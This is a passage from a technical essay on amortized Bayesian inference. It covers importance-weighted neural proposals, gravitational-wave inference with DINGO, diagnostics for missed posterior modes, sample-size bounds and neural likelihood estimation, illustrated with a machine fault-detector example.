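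These programs show that a useful model can be readable, but people wrote them piece by piece and named the parts as they went. Their readability therefore does not resolve Byrnes's concern about models learned from data. Learned programs can also be readable when people choose the building blocks, such as pen strokes in a model of handwriting, but nobody has shown that this works for a model of the world in general. Some AI safety proposals would state the latent variables in natural language. This would name them automatically, but someone would still have to check that a variable described as "red light" does not respond to pedestrians.

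## Learned proposals corrected by importance weights

Importance sampling can use the model's own scores to correct an inference network's answer. This makes the network easier to check than the meaning of a learned variable, which an engineer can only check with evidence from outside the model.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

For an observation x, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw n explanations z₁, …, zₙ from the network's distribution q(z | x).
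2. Give each one the importance weight wᵢ = p(zᵢ, x) / q(zᵢ | x).
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all n weights.

The estimated probability of a fault is then the total normalized weight of the samples that contain a fault.

After a high reading, the network returns a fault probability of 0.60. Each sampled fault has a weight of 0.015 and each sampled sound machine a weight of 0.124, the two ratios from the ELBO example. Ten samples in the expected proportions contain six faults, with a total weight of 0.090, and four sound machines, with a total of 0.495. Faults therefore carry 0.090 / 0.585 = 0.154 of the total weight, which is the exact posterior probability of a fault. The controller now leaves the machine running, as a reader of the model would predict.

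The average of these ten weights is 0.0585, which is also the evidence p(x). This holds in general for the expected weight:

E_q[w] = Σ q(z | x) · p(z, x) / q(z | x) = Σ p(z, x) = p(x).

Because q cancels, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of the evidence for any number of samples. The cancellation requires q to cover the posterior, meaning that q(z | x) is positive wherever p(z, x) is. Under the same condition, the weighted average of any quantity f(z) with a finite posterior mean converges as n grows:

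Σ wᵢ f(zᵢ) / Σ wᵢ → E_q[ w f(z) ] / E_q[w] = Σ p(z, x) f(z) / p(x) = Σ p(z | x) f(z).

The right-hand side is the posterior average of f, and q no longer appears in it. With finitely many samples the weighted average is slightly biased, but the bias vanishes as n grows, so the estimate is consistent. As long as the network covers the posterior, it affects how many samples the system needs but not the value the estimate converges to. A network that gave faults a probability of 0 would never propose one, so the weighted average would leave faults out however many samples were drawn.

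### What a poor proposal costs

Unequal weights waste samples, because a few of them determine most of the answer. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The sampling efficiency ε is the effective sample size divided by n. It is 1 when all weights are equal and 1/n when one sample has all the weight. The relative standard error of the evidence estimate is √((1 − ε) / (nε)). The table compares four proposals for the fault detector after a high reading.

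| Proposal | Weight of a fault | Weight of no fault | Efficiency | Error in evidence, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, 0.154 | 0.0585 | 0.0585 | 100% | 0 |
| Network, 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.124 | 55% | 2.9% |
| Prior, 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 32% | 4.6% |
| Guide that always returns 0.99 | 0.0091 | 4.95 | 1.4% | 27% |

Even the useless guide gives the right answer with enough samples. For quantities other than the evidence, efficiency is only a rough measure of accuracy. For instance, the prior and the useless guide estimate the probability of a fault about equally well.

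### Inference compilation

Some probabilistic programs make a different number of random choices on each run, so they have no fixed graph to invert. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, run the program forwards instead. Whenever the program reaches a random choice, a recurrent network supplies the distribution to draw the value from. The network takes as input the observation, the previous value drawn and the address of the choice, which identifies its place in the code. When a run reaches a new address, the system adds layers to the network.

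A run's weight is the likelihood of the observation, multiplied for each choice by the prior probability of the chosen value and divided by that value's probability under the proposal. In the fault detector, a run that draws "fault" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.60 = 0.015, as before.

Le and colleagues train the network by minimizing the forward KL divergence on the program's own runs. They use each batch only once, so the network cannot overfit a fixed training set. It can still overfit the model, as their tests on Captchas showed. They wrote generators for seven Captcha styles, and the trained networks recognized between 91.0% and 99.9% of the generated images, each in under a tenth of a second. On real images from Wikipedia and Facebook, recognition rates were initially below 10%. Changing the generators' priors for font size and noise raised the rates to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for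 Facebook. Importance weights, like MCMC, can correct errors in the network's proposals but not errors in the model.

*Probabilistic Surrogate Networks for Simulators with Unbounded Randomness*, a 2019 paper on replacing slow simulators, stresses that inference compilation needs both the program and the network at inference time, because the program specifies which choice comes next. The readable model therefore still determines which variables exist and how much weight each proposed explanation gets.

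### A physics simulator run as a probabilistic program

Scientists can also apply the method to simulators not designed for inference. Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model*, used SHERPA, a simulator of particle collisions, in a system of nearly one million lines of code. They redirected its calls to the random number generator so that an inference algorithm could choose the values. As a test, they set out to infer from simulated detector readings how a tau lepton, a short-lived particle, had decayed.

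Training a network with 143 million parameters on three million runs took two days on 32 computers. Computing each posterior then took less than 30 minutes on 20 computers, or under 10 computer-hours. In the example Baydin and colleagues describe, MCMC took 115 hours on one computer. The two methods agreed well in all five test cases.

Some decays are about 10,000 times as common as others, so ordinary training runs would contain very few examples of the rare ones. The researchers therefore generated training runs in which every type of decay was equally frequent. For one observation of a rare decay, the network's proposal gave the correct type the highest probability. The importance weights, which use the original prior, reduced that type's probability to a small value, in agreement with MCMC.

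The engineer who simulated faults in one machine out of 13 made the same change, which was a mistake because the results weren't weighted. Importance weights would keep the change from harming the final answer, while still letting the network train on more faults.

Every weighted sample is a complete run of the simulator. Baydin and colleagues call the results highly interpretable because each prediction is tied to specific places in the code. Readers still have to work out what the recorded choices mean, because nearly all of them, apart from the type of decay, are numbers between 0 and 1 that later code turns into physical quantities.

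### Changing sets of observations

In medical diagnosis, the known symptoms and test results differ from patient to patient. Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, train one network to handle any subset of known variables. They draw values for all the diseases and symptoms from a graphical model, hide a random selection, and train the network to predict the probability of every disease and symptom from those that remain. The network's input marks which variables are hidden.

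The best network's average error was only 0.005, but the largest error within each test case averaged about 0.3. This is a good reason to use the output as a proposal instead of a diagnosis.

Separate probabilities can make a poor joint proposal even when each one is exact. In the weather example, the network with reversed arrows treats fault and hot weather as independent. Weighting corrects this with an efficiency of 87%, so the loss is small. But suppose a symptom occurs exactly when a disease does, and both have a posterior probability of 0.001. If the algorithm draws them separately, they occur together once in a million samples instead of once in a thousand. When they do, that sample has about 1,000 times the usual weight and can outweigh all the others.

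To avoid this, Douglas and colleagues draw one variable, feed its value back to the network as if it were an observation, and then draw the next. This takes one network call per variable. A hybrid method calls the network only once, then draws each variable from the network's output with probability β, and otherwise from the graph's conditional distribution given the values already drawn. With β = 0.25, the estimates had a correlation above 95% with reference values after 250,000 samples. Sampling from the graph alone reached only 92% after two million samples.

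Mixing a broad distribution into the proposal, known as defensive sampling, also limits the largest weights. *Fortifying gravitational-wave population inference with normalizing flows* (2026) notes that this lowers efficiency in the bulk of the distribution. If a network gives faults a probability of 0, for example, drawing one sample in ten from the prior raises the proposal's probability of a fault to 0.001. The weighted estimate then converges on 0.154, with an efficiency of 4%.

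### Forty-two black-hole mergers

The most thorough test of the method comes from gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that detectors such as LIGO and Virgo record when black holes merge. Physicists infer 15 quantities from each signal, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. A waveform model predicts the signal for any values of these quantities. The model and the assumption of Gaussian noise together give a likelihood that a computer can evaluate, so the weights avoid the errors that a learned likelihood would introduce.

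Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, used importance sampling to correct the output of DINGO, a normalizing flow trained on simulated signals, and called the combination DINGO-IS. For two mergers, they compared the results with a long MCMC run and with Bilby, a standard software package that uses another sampling method. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) from the MCMC posterior for a single quantity, in thousandths of a nat.

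| Merger | DINGO alone | DINGO-IS | Bilby | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW150914 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 28.8% |
| GW151012 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 12.5% |

For GW151012, the largest divergence for any one quantity fell from 53.4 to 2.2. Physicists treat posteriors as indistinguishable if this maximum is at most 2.

Bilby's evidence estimates were slightly higher than those from DINGO-IS for both mergers, which could have meant that DINGO was missing part of the posterior. To check this, Dax and colleagues trained a separate flow on about a million Bilby samples for GW151012 and importance-weighted its samples in the same way. This gave a log evidence of −16412.89, compared with −16412.88 for DINGO-IS and −16412.73 for Bilby alone. Dax and colleagues caution that the check is not fully independent.

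They then analysed 42 mergers with 100,000 samples each. The median efficiency was 10.9% under one waveform model and 4.4% under a slower one. They estimate that standard samplers are often about 100 times less efficient. An analysis with the slower model took about ten hours, whereas a standard sampler would have needed several months.

The network could not reliably infer the phase of the wave and often returned the prior for it. The researchers therefore computed the phase's distribution from the likelihood, on a grid of 5,001 values for each sample.

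Efficiency was often low where the data had known problems. For GW200129, which contains a burst of detector noise (a glitch) and may not fit either waveform model, it was 0.1% with one model and 0.4% with the other. On data with a glitch and no signal, it was about 0.001%, the lowest value possible with 100,000 samples, which occurs when one sample has all the weight.

Dax and colleagues also attacked the network by altering its input data. Small changes barely affected its output, unlike in the attacks by Gloeckler and colleagues. Dax and colleagues attribute this to the heavy noise in the training data and to a first layer initialized with the principal components of clean signals. With large changes, they could turn pure noise into data for which the network returned almost the same posterior as for GW150914. The sampling efficiency was 0.006% on these data, compared with 1.48% on the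 real signal.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Standard samplers still produce the main results in the official gravitational-wave catalogue. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which describes the catalogue's methods, lists Bilby and another conventional algorithm for the new candidates and uses DINGO with importance weights to cross-check their results. Smaller research groups rely more on DINGO. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) used weighted DINGO samples for most events because conventional sampling would have taken days to weeks per event.

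The method is especially useful for studies that need many posteriors. In *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, Su, Yang and Wang (2026) added six possible deviations from general relativity to the model. Weighted inference took 38 minutes for GW150914 and 4.4 hours for another merger, compared with 177 and 238 hours for conventional sampling. GW150914 showed a mild deviation. To find out how often noise alone would produce one as large, they analysed 1,000 signals simulated under general relativity, and 11.5% showed one. Analysing all 1,000 by conventional sampling, at 177 hours each, would have taken about 20 years. The team also trained on more nearby mergers than they expect in nature and used the weights to restore the intended prior, much as the particle physicists did.

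*Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) reports that a newer network produces 100,000 weighted samples in five to ten minutes, compared with about an hour for the earlier system.

Loud signals remain difficult because they determine the parameters so precisely that a small error in the network puts most samples outside the plausible range. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested three simulated sources for a planned space-based detector. Efficiency was 50% at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 87, 12% at about 500 and 0.05% at about 1,000. The loudest source yielded only ten effective samples.

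Researchers often reject a result if it has too few effective samples. Caldarola, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning*, require about 500. They also found that efficiency sometimes drops when a network trained on ordinary signals receives one distorted by a massive object between its source and Earth.

Such a cutoff can bias which events remain. In *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources*, Santoliquido, Tissino and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 mergers for each of seven possible detector networks. Between 85% and 96% passed a cutoff of 1%, depending on the network. They kept only the mergers that passed for all seven networks and were loud enough to detect, 78% of the total. This selection removed nearly all the closest lower-mass mergers, whose signals are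 among the loudest.

Astronomers also use the method to study the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. In *Flow Matching for Atmospheric Retrieval of Exoplanets*, Gebhard, Wildberger and colleagues (2024) report that importance weighting corrected inaccurate network output and that low sampling efficiency identified failures.

### Does it matter that the network is opaque?

Duede argues that opacity does little harm in a network that only makes suggestions. The argument draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where a network's output only guides scientists' search for a finding, and the context of justification, where they treat the output as a finding.

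Besides the knot theorem, Duede discusses a network that predicts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists then found three known physical quantities, all related to stress in the rock, that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. The case for the revised theory rests on physics and the theory's own predictions, so it doesn't depend on how the network works.

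DINGO-IS fits this argument well for scoring a single proposed explanation. The weight depends only on the model's score and the probability with which the network proposed the explanation. A physicist can recompute both numbers without knowing why the network proposed those masses and spins.

A posterior, however, spreads probability over all possible explanations. An estimated probability of 0.154 for a fault is therefore wrong if the network missed another plausible explanation, whereas the proof of the knot theorem holds regardless of which other conjectures the network failed to suggest. The justification for the estimate still depends on one property of the network, whether its proposals cover the posterior.

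Dax and colleagues argue that training ensures coverage, because the forward KL divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to a region where the posterior probability is positive. This is a good reason to prefer that objective, but training only approximately minimizes an average over simulated data. Dax and colleagues report that on real data the network occasionally samples parts of the parameter space far too rarely. Tests on simulated data and agreement with other samplers also support coverage, but this is inductive evidence, which Duede says usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require. So importance weighting greatly reduces what scientists have to take on trust, but it does not make the network's opacity irrelevant.

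Some uses skip the weights. DINGO can return an unweighted posterior in seconds, and Dax and colleagues suggest that astronomers could use later versions to decide where to point their telescopes. A flash of light found this way needs no support from the network, but if the network gave the wrong position, the astronomers may miss the flash and never learn why. A controller that stops a machine because of an unweighted 0.60 treats the network's output as a finding, so Duede's argument does not justify the decision.

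## Errors that importance weights do not reveal

Suppose the network for the fault detector assigns a probability of 0 to a fault after a high reading. Every sample is then a fault-free machine with a weight of 0.0495. Because the weights are equal, the sampling efficiency is 100%, but the estimated probability of a fault is 0 instead of 0.154.

Defensive sampling raises the proposal's probability of a fault to 0.001, so the estimate converges on 0.154. But 90% of runs with 100 samples contain no fault, and those runs look as perfect as before. If a run contains one fault, that sample's weight of 9 exceeds the total weight of the other 99. The estimate jumps to 0.65, and the controller stops the machine. Efficiency falls to 2.4% in such a run, so the warning appears only after the sampler has drawn a fault.

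### High efficiency with most of the posterior missing

Choosing the proposal with the higher measured efficiency can therefore be a mistake. In the off-centre shaft example, the posterior has equal peaks at −3 and +3. A narrow Gaussian on the peak at +3 gives almost equal weights and an apparent efficiency near 100%, but it misses half the posterior. The wide Gaussian covering both peaks has an efficiency of 28%, but its weighted samples converge on the right answer much sooner.

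Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measured the same effect in 16 dimensions. The target distribution had eight well-separated peaks, and the sampler reproduced one of them exactly. It missed 87% of the target's probability, yet its efficiency was about 0.99. Flows trained with the reverse KL divergence reached two of the peaks and missed 78% to 87% of the probability, with efficiencies between 0.91 and 0.97. These efficiencies are far higher than those of DINGO-IS on most real black-hole mergers.

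To measure such errors, Xu compares the probability pⱼ of each peak under the target with its probability qⱼ under the sampler:

M = Σ max(0, pⱼ − qⱼ).

This missing mass consists of lost support, from peaks that the sampler never reaches, and misallocated weight, from peaks that it reaches too rarely. The table applies these definitions to the fault detector after a high reading.

| Network's fault probability | Lost support | Misallocated weight | Efficiency | Expected weight |
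|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.154 | 0 | 100% | 0.0495 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.446 | 55% | 0.0585 |

Efficiency responds to misallocated weight but not to lost support, which instead lowers the average weight. Xu proves that the expected value of the average weight is the evidence multiplied by one minus the lost support, here 0.0585 × 0.846 = 0.0495. Misallocated weight does not change this value, so anyone with an independent estimate of the evidence can detect lost support by comparing it with the average weight.

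For example, DINGO-IS and Bilby differed by 0.15 in their log evidence for GW151012. If Bilby's value had been correct, DINGO-IS would have missed 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%, of the posterior.

### Searching for the missing peaks

Independent evidence estimates are expensive, so Xu proposes a cheaper check. It relies on the idea that detecting a missed peak takes only one point inside it and a measure of its width, whereas correcting the sampler means retraining it. The check has three steps:

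1. Start an optimizer from many scattered points and let each run climb to a peak of p(z, x).
2. Estimate the probability under each peak from its height and curvature, as if it were Gaussian.
3. Draw samples from the network, assign each to the nearest peak, and compare the proportions.

For the shaft, the search would find peaks of equal height and width at −3 and +3, so each should receive half the samples. All the samples from the narrow Gaussian fall near +3, so the check gives a missing mass of 0.5.

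On two test problems with 32 peaks each, the check estimated the missing mass with an average error of about 0.001 and took 2.7% as long as training the sampler. The best conventional evidence estimates had errors of 0.008 and 0.111 and took 2.8 times as long as training. On the eight-peak problem, the check's error was 0.018 at the same 2.7% of training time, and a longer search, at 10.4%, reduced it to 0.0001. The check also takes longer in higher dimensions. It reached 19% of training time at 128 dimensions, and Xu estimates that it would equal training time at about 700.

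The check works even for samplers whose density cannot be computed, which have no importance weights. It needs second derivatives, so it does not apply to discrete variables, such as one that is either "fault" or "no fault". It can also miss peaks. To detect an incomplete search, Xu compares the peaks found by all the optimizer runs with those found by a quarter of them. Of 60 results, 16 passed this test, and 15 of those had errors below 0.01. In the other one, the full set of runs and the quarter had found the same four of eight peaks. For a cluster of 13 atoms with roughly 1,500 stable arrangements, 500 runs captured only 3% to 4% of the probability at higher temperatures.

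### Why no number of queries is enough

Xu proves that this limitation affects every method of the same kind. Suppose an algorithm evaluates p(z, x) and its first two derivatives at N points, to finite precision, and then reports the missing mass. A Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 1, added to the model far from all N points, can hold 99% of the new posterior mass, all of which the sampler misses. But the bump's density falls off so fast that the algorithm's measurements, and therefore its answer, stay the same.

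In one dimension, if the original scores integrate to 1 and the algorithm reads them to nine decimal places, such a bump is hidden when it is ten units from every queried point. A wide enough range always has room for one, because the excluded regions around N queries have a fixed size and cannot fill it. An algorithm that makes finitely many queries can therefore find missing probability but can never rule it out.

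The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the model only through these queries, but someone who reads the model may know more. The fault detector's text lists two possible explanations, so scoring both shows whether one was missed. In the shaft model, the measurement depends only on the distance from the centre and the prior is symmetric, so a peak at +3 implies another at −3. Reading the model helps less if the likelihood is a neural decoder, because nobody can tell from the decoder's weights how many peaks the posterior has.

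### How many samples a proposal needs

Covering the posterior is not enough if the proposal rarely draws from the parts that matter. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the required number of samples is roughly

n ≈ exp( KL(p ‖ q) ),

where p is the posterior and q the proposal. With far fewer samples, the estimate is probably wrong for some quantities, and with far more it is probably accurate. This is the forward KL divergence, which neural posterior estimation minimizes. Reducing it by one nat divides the required number of samples by about 2.7.

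The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence, so small errors in a large model require many more samples. Suppose several independent machines all read high, and the network returns a fault probability of 0.60 for each instead of the correct 0.154. The system draws the states of all the machines together and gives each combination a single weight, so each machine adds 0.425 nats to the divergence.

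| Machines | KL(p ‖ q) | exp(KL) | 1 / efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 70 | 420 |
| 30 | 12.7 | 340,000 | 74 million |
| 100 | 42.5 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

The right-hand column shows the number of samples needed, as estimated from the variance of the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis show with a similar example that this estimate can be much larger than necessary. An engineer could avoid the problem by weighting each machine separately if the machines were independent, but not when the model links their states.

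Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, stresses that the number of samples needed depends on how far apart the proposal and target distributions are. Adding dimensions tends to increase this distance, but high dimension does not cause the problem by itself. Even in one dimension, the minimum number of samples rises from 5 to 217 when the distance between a Gaussian proposal and a Gaussian target of the same width grows from 2 to 3.5 standard deviations.

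The rule also assumes that log(p / q) is usually close to its average under the posterior. This assumption fails for the proposal that gives a fault a probability of 0.001. That proposal is nearly right about the sound machine, which is much more probable, so the divergence is only 0.63 nats and the rule gives two samples. For a particular event, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace p with the posterior restricted to that event. A fault then requires 1 / 0.001, or about 1,000, samples. The narrow Gaussian on +3 gives every position a positive density, but it would need something like 10³¹ samples for the shaft's peak at −3.

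Practitioners cannot calculate these numbers without knowing the posterior, so they usually judge convergence from the samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that one common test, which uses the estimated variance of the result, is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the test will very probably have indicated convergence, however difficult the problem is. They suggest using the largest weight's average share of the total over many repeated runs instead, but they also give a case where this fails. If the posterior puts just over half its probability on one of a million points and the proposal draws all the points equally often, runs of a few thousand samples will usually miss that point and appear to have converged.

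### What the safeguards guarantee

Training with the forward KL divergence penalizes a network heavily for neglecting a probable explanation, but only if the training samples include it. In *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler*, Guo, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained with a forward KL loss to sample a 24-by-24 grid of magnetic spins at low temperature, where nearly all spins point up or nearly all point down, with equal probability. The network quickly collapsed into one of these two cases. The method estimated the loss from the network's own weighted samples, so a case that the network never produced added nothing to the loss.

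Neural posterior estimation avoids this feedback because its training examples come from the model. Among 10,000 simulated machines, about 90 are faulty and read high, so a network that ignored faults would have a large loss. A defect that affects one machine in a million would probably not appear among them. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (Baruah, 2025) instead draws training samples from the prior and weights them by the likelihood. This also prevents the feedback, but very few samples carry much weight when the posterior is much narrower than the prior. The trained flows left thin bridges of probability between separate peaks. Importance weights can correct this error because samples from the bridges receive low weights.

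If defensive sampling takes one draw in ten from the prior, no weight can exceed ten times the likelihood, so the fault's weight of 9 is the largest possible. This keeps the variance finite when the likelihood is bounded, but a run of practical length may still never draw a fault.

Another safeguard is to check for signs of extreme weights that have not yet appeared. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights. For a run of 1,000 samples, these are the 95 largest, according to *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018). The method replaces these weights with smoother values from the fitted curve and reports the curve's shape parameter, k. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states that a k above 0.5 indicates that the weights have infinite variance, but that smoothed estimates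 tend to be reliable when k is below 0.7.

This diagnostic works well when the proposal finds a peak but is too narrow around it. For a Gaussian posterior and a Gaussian proposal with the same mean and half the standard deviation, k is 0.75, a clear warning. But the diagnostic fits its curve only to the weights of samples that were drawn. When all the draws are sound machines, or all lie near +3, the largest weights are almost the same as the rest, and k does not show that anything is missing.

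Metropolis–Hastings correction, a form of MCMC, uses the network to propose each step and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the weights. If the network proposes "fault" with probability 0.001, the chain stays at "no fault" for an average of 1,000 steps before moving to "fault", where it stays for an average of about 180. The long-run proportion of steps at "fault" is the correct 0.154, but most 100-step chains that start at "no fault" stay there throughout and accept every proposal.

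Type systems can guarantee coverage before a program runs. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) describes a language whose compiler works out which random choices the model and the guide can make, and in what order. If the guide's choices match the model's, the guide gives positive probability to everything the posterior does. The compiler would reject a guide that draws only whole numbers for a variable that can take any positive value, or one that skips a choice the model makes. The check took a few milliseconds and handled 25 of 29 test programs, including a variational autoencoder, compared with 18 for an earlier type system.

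The language of Wang and colleagues requires the guide to make its choices in the same order as the model, which rules out many of the inverse graphs that make guides efficient. *Type-Preserving, Dependence-Aware Guide Generation for Sound, Effective Amortized Probabilistic Inference* (Li, Ven and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this restriction and generates the neural guide automatically, with coverage guaranteed by construction. In both systems the guarantee concerns only which outcomes the guide can produce, so a guide that gives a fault a probability of 10⁻¹² would pass.

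### Neural updates without correction

Some methods omit the correction. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SABI, which divides a model's unknowns into small blocks. A Markov chain updates each block in turn, given the current values of the others. For some blocks, a neural network draws the new value without an acceptance test or importance weights. This lets SABI handle models whose likelihood nobody can compute, but the chain converges to a distribution that depends on the network.

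Stevenson and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let D be the forward KL divergence of the neural updates, summed over blocks and averaged over the true posterior. If the chain starts from the true posterior, then after t passes through all the blocks, the error in any probability is at most √(tD/2). With D = 0.0001, the bound is 0.07 after 100 passes. After 20,000 passes it reaches 1, the largest error a probability can have, so it no longer guarantees anything. The guarantee therefore weakens with more passes, whereas an importance-weighted estimate becomes more accurate with more samples.

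They also prove that a small D can coexist with an almost entirely wrong result. Their construction can be read as a machine that may have a fault and may overheat:

| | True posterior | What the chain reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 2% | 98% |
| Fault | 1% | 98% |

The network's updates are exact when the machine is not overheating. When the machine is overheating, the correct fault probability is 0.5, but the network returns 0.9999. D is only 0.08 nats because overheating is rare under the true posterior. But a fault makes overheating almost certain, and the network almost always returns a fault when the machine is overheating, so once the chain reaches a state with both, it almost never leaves. Chains started from different states would all settle on the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

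In practice the errors were much smaller. One model of mathematics results for 256,416 pupils had 21,757 unknowns. A classifier trained to tell SABI's samples from those of an exact method scored 0.508 on the nine quantities shared by all countries and 0.764 on all the unknowns together, where 0.5 is chance. In a model of bicycle hire at 200 stations, the corresponding scores were 0.62 and 1.0, so the classifier could always tell the samples apart when it used all the unknowns. Stevenson and colleagues attribute this to a small but consistent bias in one group of parameters, and say that longer chains do not eliminate such errors.

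SABI's advantage is scale: it analysed 1.9 million observations from 1,427 stations in 157 minutes, while the researchers stopped a conventional sampler after a day. They suggest adding Metropolis–Hastings steps to correct SABI's network, but these steps would use a separately trained network as the reference instead of the model itself.

### When weighting contains the network's opacity

Importance weighting makes the network's inner workings irrelevant to the answer if the system can compute p(z, x) and samples each important explanation often enough to estimate its share of the posterior probability. A reader can then predict the answer from the probabilistic model alone.

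The second condition is hard to meet for explanations that the network rarely proposes. Even with 100,000 samples, the number used for each black-hole merger, an explanation needs a proposal probability of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The weights cannot show whether an explanation that never appeared had a probability below this level. Unless there is other evidence of coverage, the probabilistic model only ranks the explanations that the network proposes.

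A user who can name a hypothesis that the network neglects can score it directly with the model. For a continuous quantity, the user also needs the width of the peak, as in Xu's check. But nobody can do this for every combination of faults in a machine with thirty components, which is why the system uses a network.

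## Neural likelihoods and emulators in place of simulators

Importance weights and MCMC need p(z, x), which is too hard to compute for many scientific models. For example, an epidemic simulator takes parameters θ, such as the rate of infection, makes thousands of random choices and returns data x. Running it is easy, but computing the likelihood p(x | θ) would require a sum over every sequence of random choices that ends in x. Simulation-based inference estimates the posterior from runs of the simulator. Neural posterior estimation does this directly, while other methods train a network as a surrogate for the likelihood or the simulator and then apply Bayes' rule using the surrogate.

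Suppose engineers have written a simulator for the fault detector to use instead of a table of probabilities. The simulator works out whether the sensor reads high from the mechanics of the shaft and bearings, plus random disturbances. Anyone can read its code, but the probabilities 0.9 and 0.05 appear nowhere in it.

### Learning the likelihood in rounds

In *Sequential Neural Likelihood* (2018), Papamakarios, Sterratt and Murray train a normalizing flow q(x | θ) to approximate the likelihood. Each round has four steps:

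1. Draw 1,000 parameter values, from the prior in the opening round and from the current approximate posterior after that.
2. Run the simulator once for each value.
3. Train the network on the pairs from all rounds so far, maximizing the average of log q(x | θ).
4. Multiply the network's likelihood for the real observation by the prior, and sample from the product with MCMC.

Training minimizes KL(p(x | θ) ‖ q(x | θ)), averaged over the parameter values drawn. With enough runs, a flexible network therefore learns the right likelihood regardless of how often each value is drawn, as long as none is left out. The engineer who simulated faults in one machine out of 13 got a wrong neural posterior, but would still get the right neural likelihood. Of 10,000 such machines, about 769 are faulty and 9,231 are sound. About 692 of the faulty machines and 462 of the sound ones read high, so the network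 still learns the correct probabilities of a high reading, 0.9 and 0.05. The engineer then applies the correct prior of 0.01 when computing the posterior.

For the same reason, users can change the prior without retraining. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists this as an advantage of learning likelihoods or ratios instead of posteriors, but adds that methods that learn likelihoods or ratios need a sampling run for each observation.

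### Learning a ratio with a classifier

Neural ratio estimation avoids modelling the data's full distribution. As Miller, Weniger and Forré (2022) explain in *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference*, one trains a classifier on two kinds of pairs. In half of them, the simulator produced x from θ. In the other half, θ and x come from separate runs. If d is the probability that a perfect classifier gives to a genuine pair, then

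d / (1 − d) = p(θ, x) / ( p(θ) p(x) ) = p(x | θ) / p(x).

Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. In the fault detector, "fault" and "high" occur together with probability 0.009 in genuine pairs and 0.01 × 0.0585 = 0.000585 in mismatched ones. The ratio is 15.4, and multiplying it by the prior of 0.01 gives a posterior of 0.154. With continuous parameters, MCMC samples from the product of the ratio and the prior.

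The products for "fault" and "no fault" should sum to 1, which provides a partial check. If the ratio for "no fault" is ten times too small, the sum is 0.24. But a network that returns 1 for every pair also passes the check, and it only reproduces the prior. The check doesn't work for one popular variant, in which the network is trained to identify which of several parameter values produced x, because multiplying all its ratios for a given x by the same factor does not change the training loss. Miller and colleagues make the check work again by adding the option that none of the values produced x.

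### Emulating the simulator's output

Some simulators are slow but not random. The data are y = G(θ) + ε, where G(θ) is the simulator's output and ε is measurement noise with a known distribution. The likelihood is easy to compute after each run, but MCMC needs too many runs. *Propagating Surrogate Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) puts the usual number of steps at 10⁵ to 10⁷, with at least one run per step. At an hour per run, those steps take between 11 and 1,100 years.

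Researchers train an emulator on a modest number of simulator runs to predict G(θ), and MCMC then uses its predictions. Some instead emulate the log-likelihood, a single number that is often easier to predict, but that emulator works for only one observation.

### A wrong target

Suppose the learned likelihood gives a sound machine a probability of 0.005 of reading high, instead of 0.05. After a high reading, the posterior probability of a fault becomes

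0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.645,

and the controller stops the machine. Better sampling does not help. As *Simulation-Based Inference* notes, MCMC uses the trained network and needs no further simulations, so a perfect run converges on 0.645. Importance weights converge on it too, because they now contain the surrogate's likelihood. They even favour the wrong inference network:

| Inference network's fault probability | Efficiency, true likelihood | Efficiency, surrogate likelihood |
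|---|---|---|
| 0.154 (correct) | 100% | 35% |
| 0.60 | 55% | 99% |

Unlike a learned proposal that covers the posterior, a learned likelihood determines the answer on which the samples converge.

More data can make the error worse. Two high readings should give a fault probability of 0.766, but the surrogate gives 0.997, because its tenfold error in the likelihood of one reading becomes a hundredfold error for two.

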